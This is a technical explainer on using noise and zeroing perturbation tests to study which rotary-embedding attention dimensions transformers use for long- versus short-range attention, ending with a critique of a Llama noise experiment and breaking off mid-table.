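# Perturbation tests for finding what attention dimensions do in transformers

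## How attention uses its dimensions, and what a perturbation test is

In a perturbation test, a researcher damages a chosen part of a trained neural network, runs a task, and infers from the loss of performance what that part was for. In large language models, a common target is attention, the mechanism through which a model uses earlier words in a text. Each unit of this mechanism compares vectors that typically have 128 numbers, or dimensions. Some dimensions respond sharply to a small change in the distance between two words, while others hardly respond. Researchers add noise to some of these dimensions, or set them to zero, to learn which ones a model needs to retrieve a fact from thousands of words back and which ones it needs for nearby words.

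If only part of each vector matters at long range, a model can do less arithmetic on long documents. Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, suggest pruning the dimensions that long-range attention does not use. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) describes a method that chooses which earlier tokens to read by comparing only a small subset of dimensions.

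### From tokens to attention weights

A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each of its layers contains several attention heads that run in parallel. For every token, a head computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and the results determine how much of each value goes into its output.

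The comparison is a dot product divided by the square root of the head dimension d, and the result is the attention score:

score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d

The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

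Suppose a head has four dimensions, numbered 0 to 3, and the text so far is tokens A, B and C. The query of the current token, C, is (1, 1, 2, 0). The head divides each dot product by √4, which is 2.

| Token | Key | Part of score from dimensions 0 and 1 | Part of score from dimensions 2 and 3 | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 2, 3, 1) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.844 |
| B | (1, 1, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.114 |
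| C | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.042 |

The head gives most of its weight to A's value. Each score is a sum with one term per dimension, so we can ask what a single dimension contributes. Here dimensions 0 and 1 add the same amount to every score, and only dimensions 2 and 3 make the scores differ. Setting dimensions 2 and 3 of the query to zero makes all three scores 1, so each token gets a weight of one third. Random noise would instead push the scores up or down unpredictably. A perturbation test does the same thing in a model with hundreds of heads, where the role of each dimension can't be read from a table.

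This calculation does not depend on a token's position. Researchers call attention without added position information NoPE, short for "no positional encoding". A NoPE model can still learn something about token order because each token cannot attend to later tokens, but most open models add position information explicitly.

### Rotary position embedding

The usual way to add it is rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced. RoPE groups the d dimensions of a query or key into d/2 pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It then turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair p, counting from 0, turns by

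θ_p = base^(−2p/d) radians per token,

where the base is a fixed number, 10,000 in the original design. Values do not rotate.

Although each rotation depends on absolute position, the score depends only on the distance between the two tokens. Turning the query's arrow by mθ and the key's arrow by nθ changes the angle between them by (m − n)θ, whatever m and n are. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *On the token distance modeling ability of higher RoPE attention dimension*, write out what one pair adds to the dot product. With (a, b) for the query's two coordinates, (c, e) for the key's, and Δ for the distance m − n, the contribution is

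(ac + be) cos(θ_p Δ) + (ae − bc) sin(θ_p Δ).

The full dot product is the sum of d/2 such terms. Each pair's term is the product of the query arrow's length, the key arrow's length, and the cosine of the angle between the arrows after rotation. A pair with short arrows therefore contributes little, whatever the distance between the tokens.

Pairs turn at very different speeds. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for extending the length of text a model can handle, defines a pair's wavelength as the number of tokens it needs for one full turn, given by 2π · base^(2p/d). For d = 128 and base 10,000, the fastest pair needs about 6.3 tokens and the slowest about 54,400. In a text of 4,096 tokens, 18 of the 64 pairs never complete a turn. Newer models often use a larger base, which slows every pair except the first. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*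 (Bayram, 2026) lists bases of 500,000 for OLMo-2-7B and a million for Qwen2.5-7B. At base 500,000, the slowest pair would need about 2.6 million tokens.

### Why researchers expect a division of labour

If a query and a key have arrows of length 1 in some pair, and the arrows point the same way before rotation, the pair adds cos(θ_p Δ) to the dot product. In the fastest pair, this is 0.54 at a distance of one token, −0.99 at three, 0.56 at 1,000 and −0.39 at 1,001. In the slowest pair (base 10,000), it is still 0.99 at 1,000 tokens and 0.90 at 4,000.

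Chiang and Yogatama point out that when the answer could lie anywhere in a long document, the fast pairs may be at any angle, so no choice of query and key makes their contribution reliably positive. A slow pair can register a match at almost any distance, but its angle barely changes from one token to the next, so it is poor at telling the previous token from the one before it. A fast pair is well suited to that job. Peng and colleagues left the fast pairs alone when they extended a model's context because they consider those pairs crucial for keeping nearby tokens in order.

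The argument that RoPE biases attention toward nearby tokens is weaker. Su and colleagues presented RoPE as making the link between tokens decay with distance, but Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* They prove that for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes attention peak at exactly that distance. They also show that for random Gaussian queries and keys, the expected dot product is zero at every distance, so it does not decay.

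Trained models use their pairs less neatly than the pairs' capabilities would suggest. In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found that the slow pairs have the longest arrows on average in every layer, while certain heads that attend to a fixed relative position, such as the previous token, rely mostly on the fastest pairs. They suspect that the slow pairs carry meaning more than position, but a test of accuracy alone cannot show whether they are right. In Llama models, Hong and colleagues found that slower pairs came to dominate the score as distance grew in some heads, but they found no such relation in others. The expected division of labour may therefore hold in only part of a model, and a test that averages over all heads could miss it.

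### Two ways of storing the pairs

Programs store the pairs in a list of 128 numbers, in one of two orders. The interleaved order puts the two coordinates of pair p next to each other, at 2p and 2p + 1. The rotate-half order puts all the first coordinates in the lower half of the list and all the second coordinates in the upper half, so dimension j is paired with dimension j + 64.

| Pair | Wavelength in tokens, base 10,000 | Wavelength in tokens, base 500,000 | Interleaved positions | Rotate-half positions |
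|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0, 1 | 0, 64 |
| 16 | 63 | 167 | 32, 33 | 16, 80 |
| 32 | 628 | 4,443 | 64, 65 | 32, 96 |
| 48 | 6,283 | 118,000 | 96, 97 | 48, 112 |
| 63 | 54,400 | 2,560,000 | 126, 127 | 63, 127 |

The choice of storage order doesn't affect the scores as long as queries and keys use the same order, but it matters a great deal to an experimenter who selects dimensions by number. In interleaved storage, dimensions 0 to 63 are the 32 fastest pairs. In rotate-half storage, they are one coordinate from every pair, so comparing the lower half with the upper half doesn't compare fast dimensions with slow ones. Smaller blocks in rotate-half storage still differ somewhat in speed. The first 16 stored dimensions are one coordinate from each of the 16 fastest pairs, whereas the 16 fastest dimensions are both coordinates of pairs 0 to 7, stored at positions 0 to 7 and 64 to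 71.

The same model can use a different order in different implementations. According to the blog post *deepseek rope*, Meta's original code for Llama uses the interleaved order, while the widely used Hugging Face library runs the same model in rotate-half order after a conversion script rearranges the query and key weights. Bayram worked with four models in rotate-half order, explicitly computing each dimension's frequency and selecting dimensions by frequency.

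### The test, step by step

1. Choose a set of dimensions, and the heads in which to disturb them.
2. Perturb the set while the model runs. In a noise test the researcher adds random Gaussian numbers; in zeroing, also called masking, the researcher replaces the chosen components with zeros. The noise level, the number of dimensions and the share of heads affected together make up the dose.
3. Run a task and record the score.
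4. Compare that score with a baseline from the undamaged model and with a control, in which an equal number of other dimensions, often random ones, receive the same treatment.
5. Infer a role for the chosen set from the difference.

The control matters because setting units to zero can cause harm unrelated to their importance, a risk raised in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). The paper criticises earlier work for zeroing a supposed language region without checking that doing so harmed language selectively. Without that check, the region might instead support the model's abilities in general.

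An early test on whole heads shows the steps in use and supplied much of the vocabulary for later work on dimensions. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that copy information from far back in the text. They hid a short sentence in a long irrelevant text and had the model repeat it. A head's retrieval score is the fraction of the hidden sentence's tokens that received the head's highest attention weight as the model produced them. When scores were averaged over about 600 trials per model, only about 3 to 6 per cent of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head, and roughly half or more scored zero. Other researchers use the term "streaming heads" for heads that attend mainly to nearby text.

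Wu and colleagues then masked the strongest retrieval heads and, as a control, equal numbers of random heads. Masking 50 retrieval heads, about 5 per cent of the total, lowered every model's score on the hidden-sentence task to below 50, whereas masking random heads did much less damage. The models still wrote fluently but made up an answer. In such failures, the retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token of the text, which was acting as an attention sink, an early token that draws a lot of attention whatever its content.

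### Single and double dissociation

Wu and colleagues also ran tasks that need little retrieval. When Mistral-7B-Instruct answered exam and arithmetic questions without writing out its reasoning, masking retrieval heads made no real difference. A perturbation that harms one task and spares another is called a single dissociation. It is useful evidence, but the harmed task may just be more sensitive to damage of any kind.

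Neuropsychologists met this problem in patients with brain injuries and dealt with it by looking for the reverse case as well. Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023), in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, give the reasoning: if lesion A impairs function 1 but not function 2, and lesion B impairs function 2 but not function 1, the two areas are relatively independent. Their example is speech production, which suffers after damage to Broca's area, and speech comprehension, which suffers after damage to Wernicke's area. Applied to rotary pairs, a double dissociation would look like this:

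| Perturbed set | Task that needs distant text | Task that needs nearby text |
|---|---|---|
| Slow pairs | accuracy falls | little change |
| Fast pairs | little change | accuracy falls |

The upper row alone is a single dissociation. With the lower row added, the result can't be explained by one task being more fragile than the other, because each task survives a perturbation that damages the other. Ramminger and colleagues still caution that damage to one part of a system can disrupt a function that isn't located there.

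What counts as "little change" is set by convention. For a classical dissociation in a single patient, *Assessing the integrity of the cognitive processes involved in belief reasoning* requires that the patient be impaired on one task and within normal limits on the other, and that the difference between the two be significant. If the patient is impaired on both tasks, but significantly more on one, the result is called a "strong" dissociation, although it is a weaker finding than a classical one.

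Language models can show the two-way pattern. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of six models, removing neurons selected for language tasks lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4 per cent and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5 per cent. When neurons selected for physical reasoning were removed, the models reached wrong conclusions but still wrote well-formed sentences. Some authors use the term "double dissociation" more loosely. Bayram applies it when masking retrieval heads ruins performance on a task and masking random heads does not. That comparison is a good control, but because it uses only one task, it cannot show that the random heads do anything in particular.

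### The tasks

The hidden-sentence task is the needle-in-a-haystack test. It is easy to score and lengthen, but many models now pass it almost perfectly, so light damage to a model may not change its score.

Multi-document question answering is closer to ordinary use. In the version that Chiang and Yogatama took from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), the model receives 20 documents followed by a question. One document contains the answer, and the experimenter places it first, tenth or last. The last position is nearest the question, so the task allows a rough comparison of distances.

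RULER, by Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), consists of 13 synthetic tasks in four groups: retrieval with one or several needles, tracing chains of variable assignments, finding the most common words in a list, and question answering among distracting passages. Almost all 17 models they tested scored nearly perfectly on the plain needle test, but their scores on the full set fell sharply as the text grew longer.

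BABILong, by Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024), scatters short factual statements, such as where Mary has gone, through the text of books. Its 20 tasks require a model to combine or count the facts as well as find them.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each next token of ordinary text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Predicting the next token depends largely on nearby words, so researchers often use perplexity to check whether a perturbation has left general language ability intact. It is an imperfect substitute for a short-range task, because ordinary text also refers to names and topics introduced much earlier.

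## What noise, zeroing and other replacements do to an attention score

An attention score is a sum with one term per dimension, so we can work out what a perturbation does to it without running a model. Noise and zeroing measure different things. Noise on the keys does the most damage in dimensions where queries are large, even if those dimensions don't help the head choose between tokens, while zeroing does damage only where the dimensions made some scores higher than others.

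### Noise on the keys

Suppose a researcher adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a set S of dimensions in every key. If ε_j is the noise on token j's key and q_S is the part of the query that lies in S, token j's score changes by

q_S · ε_j / √d.

Whang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-QK*, use the same expression for the rounding errors that arise when a program stores keys at low precision. Since the query's value in each dimension multiplies the noise there, the variance of the score error is

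σ² ‖q_S‖² / d,

where ‖q_S‖² is the sum of the squared query values in S. The key's own values play no part.

The example head above has four dimensions and the query (1, 1, 2, 0). Adding noise with σ = 1 to dimensions 2 and 3 of its keys gives every score an error with a standard deviation of 1. The same noise on dimensions 0 and 1 gives an error with a standard deviation of 0.71. Noise on dimension 3 alone has no effect because the query is zero there.

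Query sizes also vary across dimensions in real models. *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (Cheong, Son and Yoo, 2026) reports several dimensions with particularly large query ranges in Llama-3.1-8B, and Barbero and colleagues found the longest vectors in the slow pairs of Gemma 7B. Adding the same amount of noise to slow and fast pairs is therefore unlikely to disturb them equally.

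For a given query, the errors on different tokens are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution, and in the formula S affects that distribution only through ‖q_S‖. So if a query is equally long in a set of fast pairs and a set of slow pairs, key noise on either set has the same distribution of effects on that query's attention weights. Within one head, a key-noise test therefore mainly measures how long the queries are in each set, and can't show whether a set carries position or meaning.

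### Noise on the queries

A head compares a token's one query with every key, so the same noise η in that query affects all the scores. Token j's score changes by η_S · k_{j,S} / √d, so tokens with similar keys in S get similar errors.

Errors that all tokens share have no effect. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies every exponential in the softmax by e^c, and the division by their sum cancels the factor. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, used this property to show that a constant added to every key is redundant in ordinary dot-product attention. What can change the weights is the difference between two tokens' errors, which has variance

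σ² ‖k_{i,S} − k_{j,S}‖² / d.

*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) reaches a matching result for the head's output, where the effect of small query noise depends on how far each key lies from the attention-weighted average key.

Query noise, unlike key noise, acts differently on fast and slow pairs. If two neighbouring tokens have identical key arrows before rotation, their arrows in the fastest pair differ by 0.96 of their length after rotation, so query noise in that pair changes the two scores by different amounts. In the slowest pair (base 10,000), the arrows differ by only about 0.0001 of their length, or 0.12 if the tokens are 1,000 positions apart. Noise in a slow pair of the query therefore tends to raise or lower the scores of a whole neighbourhood together, to the extent that its keys are similar.

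Some experiments add noise to both the query and the key. The score's error is then the sum of the two separate errors and a third term from the product of the two noises, whose variance is σ⁴ times the number of dimensions in S, divided by d. With noise of σ = 2 on 64 of 128 dimensions, this third term alone gives each score an error with a standard deviation of 2.8, regardless of the model's queries and keys. If the noise is strong enough, this term therefore outweighs any difference between sets of equal size.

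### Zeroing

Zeroing the dimensions in S subtracts their whole contribution, q_S · k_{j,S} / √d, from token j's score. Zeroing them in the query, the keys or both has the same effect, because each term is a query value multiplied by a key value.

In the example head, zeroing dimensions 0 and 1 lowers all three scores by 1, so the attention weights don't change. Adding noise with σ = 1 to the same dimensions of the keys gives each score a separate random error with a standard deviation of 0.71. The dimensions would therefore look important in a noise test but useless in a zeroing test. Both results would be correct, because the head doesn't use these dimensions to tell the three tokens apart, but errors in them can still change its attention weights.

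One dimension can also mask another's contribution to the score. *DeCo-Attention* (2026), a paper on rounding errors in low-precision attention, points out that large products of opposite sign cancel in the score while their rounding errors remain. Zeroing two such dimensions together would change the score little, but zeroing only one would change it a lot.

Zeroing also removes any constant part of the keys. In a NoPE model this is harmless, because the constant part adds the same amount to all of a query's scores and cancels in the softmax. In a RoPE model, the constant part is rotated by a different angle at each position, so its contribution varies with distance and doesn't cancel.

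Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, examined one head of Phi-1, a language model with 16 rotary pairs per head. In that head, the average query and the average key both have large magnitudes in pair 12, and the angle between them makes their product strongly negative. At short distances, the pair contributes about −35 to the dot product, or −4.4 to the score after division by √64. The pair rotates by less than 5 degrees over 50 tokens and by less than half a circle over the full context of 2,048 tokens.

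Jonasson calculated how the head's average scores would change without this pair. Up to a distance of about 50 tokens, they would all rise by almost the same amount, which the softmax cancels. Farther back, the pair lowers scores that the other pairs would make high, so without it the head would attend to certain distant tokens. Removing a slow pair can therefore give a head too much long-range attention instead of too little. Either change could lower accuracy on a retrieval task.

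The same pair also contributes to the head's attention sinks. Of more than 800 tokens, only the two sinks had keys whose product with the average query was positive in this pair, so zeroing the pair would also remove that advantage.

### Whole pairs and single members

Noise of equal strength on both coordinates of a rotary pair has no preferred direction, so rotating it doesn't change its distribution. If the noise has covariance σ²I, its covariance after a rotation R is R(σ²I)Rᵀ = σ²I. A researcher can therefore add such noise before or after the rotation with the same result. Zeroing a whole pair also gives the same result before or after the rotation, because a rotated zero vector is still zero.

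Noise on only one member of a pair does have a direction, and the order then matters. Let the query's arrow have length L and make an angle α with the perturbed coordinate before rotation. Let m be the query's position and Δ its distance from the key. The variance of the score error is

- σ² L² cos²(α + θ_p Δ) / d if the noise enters the key before rotation,
- σ² L² cos²(α + θ_p m) / d if it enters after rotation.

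The first formula follows from Cheong and colleagues' expression for an error made before rotation, in which the rotation matrix stands between the query and the error. Under this formula, the dose depends on the distance between the two tokens. If α is zero, noise on one member of the fastest pair has 98 per cent of the variance of whole-pair noise at a distance of three tokens, but 17 per cent at two. In the slowest pair, the share is still about 80 per cent at 4,000 tokens. Under the second formula, all keys receive the same dose for a given query, but the dose changes with the query's position in the text. Scores then depend on absolute position, which RoPE was designed to avoid.

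A researcher who adds noise to the lower half of the list in rotate-half storage creates this situation in every pair.

### Why longer texts are easier to disturb

A given amount of score noise can do more harm in a longer text even if the perturbed dimensions have nothing to do with distance. Consider a head in which the needle scores 12 above N distractors, all of which have equal scores. The needle's weight is

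e¹² / (e¹² + N),

and e¹² is about 163,000. Now give the distractors independent score errors with a standard deviation of 2, and leave the needle's own score unperturbed. An error of +2 multiplies a distractor's exponential by 7.4, while an error of −2 multiplies it by 0.14, so the gains outweigh the losses. For Gaussian errors with standard deviation s, the average factor is e^(s²/2), which is e² or 7.4 here. The noise therefore multiplies the distractors' expected total by 7.4. Using that expected total gives these weights:

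| Number of distractors | Needle's weight without noise | Needle's weight with noise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.997 | 0.978 | 0.019 |
| 4,000 | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.130 |
| 32,000 | 0.836 | 0.408 | 0.428 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.140 | 0.022 | 0.118 |

The noise divides the needle's odds against the distractors by 7.4 at every length. With 4,000 distractors, the odds drop from 41:1 to 5.5:1, and the needle still gets most of the weight. With 32,000, they drop from 5.1:1 to 0.7:1, and the distractors get most of the weight. With a million, the needle gets little weight even without noise. Sensitivity to the noise therefore rises with length only until the head begins to fail without it.

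The actual total is typically within about 12 per cent of the expected total with 4,000 distractors, and within about 4 per cent with 32,000. Park (2026), in *Beyond Multiplicity Correction*, proves that in the limit of very many Gaussian distractors, the logarithm of their total is log N + s²/2, provided s is no more than √(2 log N), which is 4.1 for 4,000 distractors. When s is larger, a few extreme scores make up most of the total, and the formula overestimates it. Park also shows that, for a fixed error variance, positive correlation among distractors lowers the expected logarithm of the total. Noise on queries gives similar keys similar errors, so it can do less harm than equally large independent errors from noise on keys.

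In a real noise test, the needle's score would vary too. If the noise lowered it by 2, the needle's weight would be 0.43 with 4,000 distractors and 0.09 with 32,000.

Some published bounds on attention errors don't depend on context length. *FAD-KV* (2026) proves that the attention weights change by at most 2QE/√d in total, where Q bounds the norm of the query and E bounds the error in any key. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (2026) gives another such bound. Both are worst-case limits for errors of bounded size. How much of the permitted change occurs depends on how evenly attention is split between the needle and the distractors, which varies with the number of distractors.

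The example is simpler than real text, where distractors are not equal. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports measured score gaps between the target passage and other passages. When a tenth of the distractors closely resembled the target, they accounted for about 97 per cent of the distractors' total weight. The number of distractors that closely resemble the target can therefore matter more than the number of tokens. Still, there is evidence that larger numbers alone hurt trained models. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures in very large collections to attention weight spreading out as the collection grows.

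This makes a common result of perturbation tests ambiguous. Suppose noise on the slow pairs ruins retrieval from a long text but not from a short one. The slow pairs might carry long-range information, but noise on any other pairs could have had the same effect if it disturbed the scores equally. To find out, a researcher needs to add noise to the fast pairs that disturbs the scores by the same amount, and test at the same text length.

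### When a head switches to another token

Heads that concentrate their attention on one token respond abruptly to noise. Menary and colleagues show that very small errors in queries or keys barely change such a head's output, but once the errors on two tokens differ by more than the gap between their scores, the head switches to the wrong token. They call this switch circuit collapse.

Menary and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers trained to do addition, randomly changing the lengths of the vectors instead of adding noise to individual dimensions. In their main model, 1 per cent of the concentrated attention patterns collapsed at 11 per cent noise. In two variants, the same share collapsed at 7.5 and 5.5 per cent. When they disturbed queries, keys and the information passed between tokens in every layer, 1 per cent noise lowered accuracy by 10 per cent or more. Heads with diffuse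 attention accounted for most of the loss at low noise levels, although Menary and colleagues caution that these heads may simply be more common or more important to the task.

The percentages don't apply directly to noise on dimensions. Changing a query's length multiplies all its scores by the same factor, so it cannot by itself change which token scores highest, but noise that changes the query's direction can. The general pattern should still hold. A head with a wide gap between its top two scores may show no damage at a low noise level and fail suddenly at a higher one, so a test at a single level could miss the head's role entirely.

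### Choosing a replacement value

Researchers can replace an activation, a number the network computes while it runs, with zero or with another value. Each choice removes something different and relies on a different assumption about the activations.

| Replacement | What it removes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The average value and all variation around it | The rest of the model treats zero as neutral |
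| Mean over reference texts | Variation around the average | The average is a plausible value, even if no token ever has it |
| Value from another input | The link between the value and the current text | Values from the two inputs are interchangeable apart from the information under test |
| Fitted constant | Variation, at the lowest possible cost to performance | One constant can serve for all inputs to the task |
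| Original plus noise | Precision, but not the original value | The noisy values stay within a range the model can handle |

Li and Janson (2024) argue in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that the choice of replacement matters because a replacement may insert misleading information as well as delete information. The deletion is the effect a researcher wants to measure. Misleading information can make later layers treat the input as a different one, or give them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Li and Janson call this spoofing, and to reduce it they search for the constant that least harms the model's predictions on the task.

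The comparison used GPT-2-small and sentences that the model must complete with the name of the person who receives an object. For the median component, the fitted constant caused 11 per cent as much damage as zeroing, 33 per cent as much as the mean, and 18 per cent as much as a value from a random other input. All four replacements delete the same amount of information, so the extra damage from the other three must come from spoofing. By these figures, about nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zeroing was an artefact of the replacement. But the components in this experiment were whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, and the share could be quite different for a few dimensions of a query.

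In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted prompts either by adding strong Gaussian noise to the vectors for key words or by swapping those words for similar ones. They then restored parts of the network to see which ones repaired the answer. The two methods picked out different attention heads in GPT-2 small. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of restoring a part was two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps, although word swaps could give the higher peak in arithmetic tasks. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model's activations outside their normal range, and they recommend word swaps.

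Later work has not settled on one replacement. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses zeroing because mean replacement often barely distinguished groups of heads in preliminary trials. The paper treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the head when nothing replaces it. This limit is sensible because Li and Janson's results suggest that some of the sharper contrast under zeroing could come from spoofing. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that several methods that were good at finding important components when replacements came from another input did much worse under zeroing. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) repeated its zeroing experiments with mean replacement and reached the same conclusions.

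One reason for the mixed results is that averages differ in size. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damages a model's weights instead of its activations, and the overall mean of those weights was so close to zero that zeroing and mean replacement had nearly the same effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) splits the estimated effect of removing a feature from a model's activations into a part due to the feature's mean and a part due to its variation. Under zeroing, the variation part was larger in 52 per cent of estimates for GPT-2 but in only 17 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, which had just 23 estimates. When the mean accounts for that much of the effect, zeroing a feature is a very different test from replacing it with its mean.

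Putting the same constant into the S part of every key after rotation adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, which cancels in the softmax. Zero, the mean and a fitted constant therefore give identical attention weights. If the constant goes into the keys before rotation, it acts as a preference for certain distances. A constant in the query doesn't cancel in either case, because it is multiplied by a different key at each token. In Jonasson's Phi-1 head, replacing pair 12 of each query with its average before rotation would preserve the advantage of the attention sinks, while zeroing the pair would remove it. Replacement values from another text should come from before the rotation or from the same position, because otherwise they encode the wrong position.

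### Matching doses between sets

Experiments that compare fast with slow pairs usually add equal noise to equal numbers of dimensions. The variance formula shows that this doesn't ensure equal effects on the scores. To equalize the effect of key noise, σ for each set of dimensions must be inversely proportional to the length of the query within that set. In the example head, noise with σ = 1.41 on dimensions 0 and 1 disturbs the scores as much as noise with σ = 1 on dimensions 2 and 3.

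If the researcher matches key noise exactly, by adjusting σ separately for every query, noise on the fast and slow pairs has the same distribution of effects on each query's weights, so there is almost no difference to detect within one head. If the researcher matches only the average over a model, a difference can remain, but it may reflect which heads and tokens have long queries in the fast pairs and which have them in the slow pairs. Matched query noise and zeroing are more informative, because their effects depend on what the keys contain.

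Zeroing has no noise level to adjust. Its strength is how much the removed contribution, q_S · k_{j,S} / √d, varies from token to token, because the softmax cancels any part that is the same for every token. The researcher can choose sets of dimensions for which this variation is similar, or zero progressively more pairs and plot the loss of accuracy against the variation.

It is safer to measure how much a perturbation changes the attention scores than to infer it from σ or the number of dimensions. *Kitty* (2025), a paper on compressing stored keys, shows one way to do this. It reduces the precision of one key dimension at a time in Qwen3-8B and records the mean squared change in the scores. For perturbation tests, one would first subtract the average change across tokens, because that average has no effect on the attention weights. The measurement should cover every query head that uses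 the perturbed keys, since several query heads share one set of keys in many current models.

Random controls should also be matched to the target set. Li and Subramani match them by size and type of component. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for whole heads in GPT-2 small, with 1,000 random draws and a second set of controls from the same layers. The five heads that had looked most important on one part of the data had a larger effect when ablated than both sets of controls on another part. Using many draws gives a better estimate of the damage to expect from an arbitrary choice, because a single random set could by chance contain very short or very long queries. For rotary dimensions, the draws should consist of whole pairs and have about the same measured effect on the scores as the target set.

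## Adding noise to the lower and upper dimensions of Llama models

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Homogeneous Attention*, used a noise test while looking for a way to reduce the memory that language models need for long texts. As a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them, so the cache grows with every token. Existing methods shrink it by discarding whole tokens or by storing every dimension less precisely. Liu and colleagues wanted to compress only the dimensions that a model doesn't need at long range. They tried their method, FourierAttention, on two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B.

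### The attention maps

Liu and colleagues first averaged attention scores over 32 sentences of 16 tokens each, separating the contribution of dimensions 0 to 69 from that of dimensions 70 to 127. The lower dimensions gave higher scores to the most recent tokens, while the upper ones gave higher scores to the first tokens of the sentence, which often act as attention sinks.

Sentences of 16 tokens are too short to show much about long-range attention. With the base of 500,000 that Bayram lists for Llama-3.1-8B, only the 12 fastest of the 64 dimension pairs rotate by a quarter of a circle or more over 15 tokens, the greatest distance in such a sentence. The first token is the most distant one and also the likely sink, so the maps don't show whether it receives attention because it is far away or because it is a sink.

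The maps give no obvious reason to draw the boundary at 70 either, and Liu and colleagues don't explain it. It may come from earlier work by the same first author. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, define a "critical dimension", which is the number of dimensions whose pairs complete at least one turn within the text length used in training:

2 ⌈(d/2) · log_base(T / 2π)⌉

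Here T is the training length in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. For Llama 2, with base 10,000 and a training length of 4,096, the result is 92. *LongLLaDA* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists a training length of 8,192 for Llama 3, and with base 500,000 the formula gives 70. The boundary probably comes from this calculation, although Llama-3.1-8B can handle texts much longer than 8,192 tokens.

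### The noise result

Liu and colleagues checked the split by adding Gaussian noise to one set of dimensions at a time and running a needle-in-a-haystack test on texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

| Dimensions with noise | Average needle score |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0 |
| 0 to 69 | 97.02 |
| 70 to 127 | 53.20 |

They concluded that the upper dimensions are indispensable for long-range information and that the lower ones specialise in local context.

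The number of dimensions doesn't explain the large gap, because the more harmful noise affected 12 fewer of them. A difference in how strongly the noise perturbed each set might explain it. Liu and colleagues don't report the noise level, or whether they perturbed queries, keys or values. If they perturbed keys, equal noise would have disturbed the scores more wherever the queries were larger. Chiang and Yogatama found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weights that produce the queries tend to be larger for the slower dimensions. Noise in the upper set may therefore have disturbed the scores more, even if the noise level was the same for both sets.

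Noise on the values alone probably didn't cause the gap. Values don't rotate, so their dimensions have no built-in order, and there is no reason for the last 58 to matter so much more than the first 70. In *The Heterogeneous Feature of RoPE-based Attention in Long-Context LLMs*, a talk on this line of research, Liu also attributes the different roles to "qk dimensions", meaning those of queries and keys.

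Liu and colleagues do not directly test the claim about local context, because they report no task that depends mainly on nearby words. The needle test score of 97.02 is even slight evidence against the claim. To pass the test, a model has to understand the question and write the answer in the right word order, and both depend on nearby tokens. If the noise had seriously damaged local processing, the score should have dropped. Either the noise was too weak to cause such damage, or the model did not need precise values in the lower dimensions. A second noise level and a short-range task would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

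*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) provides better evidence for the local role of fast pairs. It examines heads that attend to tokens a fixed distance back, a pattern that appears as a diagonal line in an attention map. Removing the fast pairs from these heads' scores weakened the pattern most, and removing the slow pairs weakened it least. This agrees with what Barbero and colleagues found in previous-token heads. But the result concerns the shape of attention, and we can't infer from a weaker diagonal how much worse a model would do on a local task.

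Noise on the upper dimensions clearly harmed retrieval, which gives some support to the long-range half of the conclusion. However, Liu and colleagues report failures at all the needle depths and text lengths they tested. If the upper dimensions mattered specifically for distant text, the models should have retrieved needles close to the question more reliably than distant ones. Failures at every depth suggest that the noise damaged something retrieval needs at any distance. This could be the attention sink, or the matching of a question to a relevant passage by meaning, which slow pairs can do over short and long distances.

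### Which pairs the first 70 dimensions contain

All of this assumes that the lower dimensions are the fast ones, which depends on the storage order.

| Storage order | Dimensions 0 to 69 | Dimensions 70 to 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved | Both coordinates of pairs 0 to 34 | Both coordinates of pairs 35 to 63 |
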